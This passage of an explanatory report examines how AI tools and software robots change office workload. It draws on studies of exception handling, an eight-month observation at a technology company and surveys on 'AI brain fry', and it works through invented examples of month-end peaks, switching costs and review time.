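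Sorting code by risk is hard, partly because size is a poor guide. Changing one line of a permission check can expose every customer's data, while a thousand lines of new documentation may be harmless. If an AI system does the sorting, a mistake could send dangerous code past every human reviewer. Reading a random sample of the code that skips review would help reveal such mistakes. In the example based on He and colleagues' figures, 99 of every 310 pull requests had no human review. Reading one in ten of those would add about ten reviews to the 211 that people were already doing, or roughly 5% more.

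## Office work: handling exceptions and AI agents across several processes

Developers who review AI-written code check one kind of work, but an office employee may have to handle exceptions from several automated processes, such as an invoice that doesn't match its order, an expense claim without a receipt and a refund above the automatic limit. Each process has its own rules and often its own software.

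### Software robots and the cases they pass on

Many offices automated routine work before they had AI agents. In robotic process automation, a "software robot" follows fixed rules and usually operates other programs through their screens, as an employee would. *Automating the Audit of Electronic Invoices with a Software Robot* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes one at a Taiwanese hospital. The robot downloads invoice data and compares it with the hospital's records while the auditors are out of the office, so they only have to look into the mismatches.

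*Theorising Robotic Process Automation as Socio-Technical Change* (Doolin, Techatassanasoontorn and colleagues, 2025) follows a university that used a software robot to process applications from school leavers. The robot checked each straightforward application and produced a provisional offer, then listed the rest in an exceptions report for the admissions staff.

Sometimes the report included applications that the robot should have been able to handle, and one admissions officer wondered, "Why is this in my workload?" Staff learned what caused these failures, corrected the record and left it for the robot to process the next day. During office hours, the student records system could be so slow that the admissions manager thought a person would have been quicker than the robot. New versions of that system sometimes stopped the robot from working at all, and staff went back to processing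 applications by hand until developers fixed it.

The robot saved less time than the university had expected. Nobody could say exactly how much time it saved, because the university had not paid for the reporting software and relied on incomplete traces in the student records system. Most of the staff still liked the robot. One staff member preferred applications that required some thought, but another missed the routine ones, which had been a chance "to give the brain a rest".

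Waizenegger and Techatassanasoontorn (2022), in *When robots join our team*, interviewed 18 people at a financial institution in New Zealand, where a single controller managed sixty robots. The controller's job was to keep the robots running, while employees in other teams checked their output, so the ratio doesn't show that one person can supervise sixty robots alone. When one robot broke down in front of the researchers, the controller needed help from a colleague and the process owner to find the cause.

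Some employees said the robots had lightened their work, and one had come to enjoy her job much more. Others double-checked what the robots produced. One employee, whose task came directly after a robot's, said she would get the blame if she didn't recheck everything and something went wrong. Process owners had a dashboard showing the labour hours saved. A figure like that will be too high unless someone subtracts the time spent double-checking.

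Surveys of people who work with software robots don't show a general increase in workload. *For Better or for Worse* (2022), a study of 420 employees at a Dutch ministry, found that those who used robots more had less autonomy and less varied work. It found no link between robot use and exhaustion or the amount of information employees had to process, though the researchers had expected both to be higher with more robot use. *Human–bot co-working* (Zhu and Kanjanamekanant, 2022), a survey of 128 users, found that burnout was higher where work had become more intense and lower where people had more autonomy.

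### When one person covers several processes

In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the research on cockpits and control rooms applies to offices. They searched the journal *Human Factors*, found 75 papers on how people interact with automation, and analysed the 52 that seemed relevant. They argue that the effects on mental workload are worse in offices because an employee may take over tasks in several processes.

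The paper proposes this in one sentence and does not test it. Vu and colleagues list the effect of task allocation on mental workload as a question for future research. Their review also includes evidence that automation can raise workload at first, and that the increase shrinks as people learn. The increase might not shrink for someone who sees only a few exceptions a month from each process and has little chance to learn any of them well.

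In an invented example, one employee handles the exceptions from four automated processes: supplier invoices, expense claims, refunds and payroll changes. Each process produces 30 exceptions a month, and each exception takes 12 minutes to resolve. The employee therefore spends 24 of 150 monthly working hours on exceptions.

Half of the exceptions arrive in the last two days of the month, when all four processes have deadlines. When an exception comes from a different process than the previous one, the employee needs eight minutes to recall the rules, open the right system and find out where the software stopped. If the exceptions arrive in random order, this happens about three times in four.

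| | Whole month | Last two days |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | 150 hours | 15 hours |
| Resolving exceptions | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| Recalling rules | 12 hours | 6 hours |
| Share of available time | 24% | 120% |

This employee can't finish the existing work in the last two days, even without meetings or breaks. A manager who looked only at the monthly figure might give the employee a fifth process.

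Covering several processes can be efficient if their busy days fall at different times. If the daily number of exceptions from each of n processes has a standard deviation of s, the standard deviation of the total is s√n when the processes are unrelated and ns when they all rise and fall together. For four processes, that is 2s or 4s, so a shared deadline that makes them rise and fall together doubles the variation. Waymo's remote agents faced the same problem in the blackout, but month-end peaks in an office are predictable.

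The office could therefore move the deadline for expense claims to the middle of the month. The employee would have 45 exceptions from three processes in the last two days, which would take about 13 hours, including time to recall the rules. Alternatively, the employee could handle all the exceptions from one process before starting the next, which would work about as well. With four processes a day, the employee would spend only about an hour recalling rules over the two days. The drawback is that an urgent refund might arrive just after the employee had finished the day's refunds.

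If better software halved the number of exceptions, the work in the last two days might fall by only a third, from 18 hours to 12, because the employee would use each set of rules less often and could need 16 minutes to recall them instead of eight. If an update stopped the invoice robot at the end of the month, as happened to the university's robot after some updates, 400 invoices at three minutes each would add 20 hours.

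### Eight months at a technology company

Unlike the employee in the example, who has no say in how many processes to cover, people using AI may take on more work by choice. In February 2026, *Harvard Business Review* published interim results from a study by Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley. They studied a US technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. According to heise online's *Study*, the company provided AI tools but did not require anyone to use them.

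Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* reports that the researchers observed work at the company two days a week. Ye told Laura Counts, in an interview for the university, that she also sat in on meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews. Ye asked people to describe their work and explain what they now attempted that they wouldn't have before.

Ye described three changes. People took on tasks that someone else would previously have done, or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so they had fewer real breaks. They also kept several pieces of work going at once, with AI running in the background while they reviewed code, wrote documents or attended meetings. Some ran several agents at the same time.

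*In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an employee who had expected AI to save time: "you don't work less. You just work the same amount or even more." People also felt pressure to keep up when they saw colleagues getting more done.

Employees often enjoyed prompting and experimenting, but looking back on their work as a whole, some said they felt busier and more stretched. A workload questionnaire given after each task could easily miss this, because the strain seems to come from the number of tasks and the loss of breaks between them.

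Eight months of observation can reveal habits that people might not think to mention in a survey, such as prompting over lunch. But the researchers studied a single technology company, where people may be unusually keen to try new tools, and had no comparison group without AI. Their methods are better suited to showing how work expands than to measuring the added hours. Ye's concerns about poorer judgement and more errors are also more a warning than a measured result.

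### The survey behind "AI brain fry"

In March 2026, the same magazine published a study by researchers from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside. According to Search Engine Journal, they had surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies in January, 41% of them leaders. *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (Axios, 2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools too much, "beyond one's cognitive capacity", which the researchers call "AI brain fry".

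The wording makes that figure hard to interpret. Someone who was tired after a long day with AI had to decide whether AI was the cause, and a single bad afternoon counted as much as a daily problem. Isarta's *Brain Fry* reports that, according to one of the study's authors, the fatigue goes away when people take a break. The share of people who reported the fatigue ranged from 6% in legal jobs to 26% in marketing.

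People whose jobs involved a lot of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those with little, according to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*. *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives reading and interpreting AI-written text as an example of work that needs more oversight. People were also more likely to report brain fry if they felt AI had increased their workload. The researchers suggest that oversight and added workload both make people responsible for more results in the same amount of time.

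That explanation fits the evidence on checking from clinics and software teams, but a survey taken at one time can't confirm it, because companies may give the most AI to people who already have demanding jobs. Among those with brain fry, 34% intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of the others, but people unhappy at work for other reasons may be more likely to blame AI for their tiredness.

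The survey's best-known result concerns the number of AI tools. People rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how much they agreed that AI had made them more productive.

| AI tools used | Average rating |
|---|---|
| One | 3.3 |
| Two | 3.8 |
| Three | 4.1 |
| Four or more | 3.7 |

Rogelberg writes that productivity "plummeted" with four or more tools, but those workers still rated it higher than people with one tool did, and nearly the same as people with two. The groups were different people, so the results don't show what would happen if someone with three tools got a fourth. The number of tools is also a poor guide to how much someone has to manage, since one tool can run ten agents.

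The study also found that people reported less burnout when AI replaced routine tasks, though not necessarily less mental fatigue. ITPro quotes the researchers as explaining that burnout questionnaires focus on physical and emotional distress, whereas acute mental fatigue comes from overusing attention and memory. Someone could therefore feel better about their job over a year and still be more tired by the end of each afternoon.

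### BCG's larger survey

BCG sells advice on how to use AI, so it has an interest in both the problems it reports and the solutions it recommends. Its later survey, *AI at Work* (2026), covered 11,749 people in 14 markets, who reported the following effects of AI on their work.

| Effect of AI | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Took over simpler tasks and left complex, high-stakes work | 67% |
| Increased time spent reviewing and correcting AI output | 52% |
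| Shifted roles toward managing and directing AI | 47% |
| Increased decision making | 41% |

Among regular users of AI, 41% reported a higher cognitive load and 67% reported enjoying their work more. Only about a third of all respondents were employees with no managerial responsibilities. Higher load was more common among leaders (48%) than among these employees (37%), so the 41% figure somewhat overstates the effect on ordinary staff.

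People can also welcome a higher load. Among those who had used AI regularly for less than six months, the share who enjoyed their work was 43 percentage points higher if their cognitive load had increased. Among those who had used it for more than a year, the difference was 21 points. Some of these people may have had too little to think about before.

In a press release, BCG (2026) said that nearly half of respondents spend more time managing and directing AI than doing the work itself. The survey results support a weaker claim, that their roles have shifted toward managing and directing AI. This would be true of someone whose time spent on it rose from 5% to 15%.

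BCG also reports that 42% of regular users who aren't managers save at least a full workday a week. But people can greatly overestimate the time they save, as computer logs showed in one pilot of AI scribes.

### Checking, switching and refilling

At least three things could explain why people find work with AI more demanding. They have to check its output, they switch between more processes, and they or their managers fill the time it saves with more work. A survey that measures only strain can't separate these causes.

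Suppose an employee writes ten reports in a 40-hour week. Each takes three hours to draft and one hour to check. AI cuts drafting to 36 minutes, so each report now takes 1.6 hours, and ten take 16 hours. If the employee fills the rest of the week with more reports, they write 25 in total and spend 25 hours a week checking instead of ten.

In a survey, this employee would truthfully say that AI had increased the time they spend on review. Each report takes no longer to check than before, and the increase comes entirely from using the time saved on drafting to write more reports. Better AI drafts would reduce review time only if they needed less checking. If drafting became faster still, the employee would write more reports and spend more of the week checking them.

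Employees may fill the freed time with more work themselves, as they did at the technology company, or managers may fill it for them. At the New Zealand institution, robots freed enough time for one team to take over work from neighbouring teams. The Conversation's *What if your colleague is a bot?* adds that employees who remain after a company replaces some staff with robots may have to pick up their former colleagues' other tasks, which would make them busier even if the robots worked perfectly.

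Switching is harder to detect because people rarely record it. In the month-end example, it takes up a third of the employee's time in the last two days, but a count of completed exceptions would not include it. The employee might blame the robots for being unreliable, but could have comfortably handled the same number of exceptions in that time if they had all come from one process.

Studies that measured working time instead of asking people about it have mostly found modest changes. AI scribes saved clinicians only minutes a day in the largest study. At the software company that told its staff to double their output, extra working days explained little of the gain. These results don't support claims that AI generally makes working days much longer or usually saves a whole day a week.

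They may not apply to every office. A clinician's appointments limit how much extra work can fit into a day, whereas someone in marketing can start another project at any time. Hours also measure only part of the load. The report writer works 40 hours a week before and after the introduction of AI, but the share of that time spent checking rises from a quarter to more than 60%.

A company could separate the causes with an experiment in which some teams use AI to produce the same amount as before and others are free to take on more. Within each group, some employees would work on a single process and others on several. If strain rose only in the teams that took on more, refilling the saved time with new work would be the main cause. If it also rose among people with a fixed amount of work in a single process, checking the AI's work would be the more likely cause.

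### Limits, owners and protected time

Limiting how many tasks an employee works on at once is meant to reduce switching. Suppose an employee has four tasks that each need an hour of attention. If the employee does them one after another, the average completion time is 2.5 hours. If the employee rotates between them every 15 minutes, the average is more than 3.5 hours, even if switching takes no time. If each switch takes three minutes, the last task also finishes 45 minutes later.

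If an agent needed 20 minutes to produce something, an employee limited to one task would have nothing to do while waiting. A limit of two or three tasks from the same process may be a reasonable compromise, since the employee would not have to recall a new set of rules at each switch. The brain fry survey doesn't establish three as the right number, because it counted tools, not tasks. A limit also does little about refilling, since an employee can work on one task at a time and still take on too many in a week.

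Each type of exception also needs a clear owner, because otherwise people may handle an exception twice or not at all. In BCG's survey, half of the regular AI users who had heard of agents said their company had no clear guidance on managing teams of people and AI. Naming an owner doesn't reduce the number of exceptions, so one person put in charge of all four processes would be overloaded. The owner needs a deputy for the busiest days.

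The owner should also be able to get the software changed. At the university, admissions staff could correct individual records, but only a developer could change the robot's settings. The developers' managers have little reason to prevent exceptions if they never see how much time exceptions take. A monthly list of the most time-consuming exceptions, sent to whoever maintains the robot, would give them a reason to prevent those exceptions.

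Ranganathan and Ye recommend that employees deal with non-urgent AI output in batches, keep some periods free from interruption, and pause before major decisions to consider a counterargument. They based this advice on problems they had observed at a company, not on a test of the remedies. Batching should reduce switching, as in the month-end example, where the work then takes 13 of the 15 available hours. But if the employee also had five hours of meetings in those two days, the work still wouldn't fit, so managers would also have to avoid scheduling meetings in the time set aside for it.

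Protected time will not lower anyone's workload if output targets stay the same, because people can make up the lost time in the evening. Managers also have to decide how much of the saved time to fill. BCG warns that saved time "leaks out of the organization" unless companies redirect it, but some of that time may replace the rest that employees used to get from easier tasks. In the report writer example, a target of 20 reports a week would double the original output and still leave eight hours free.
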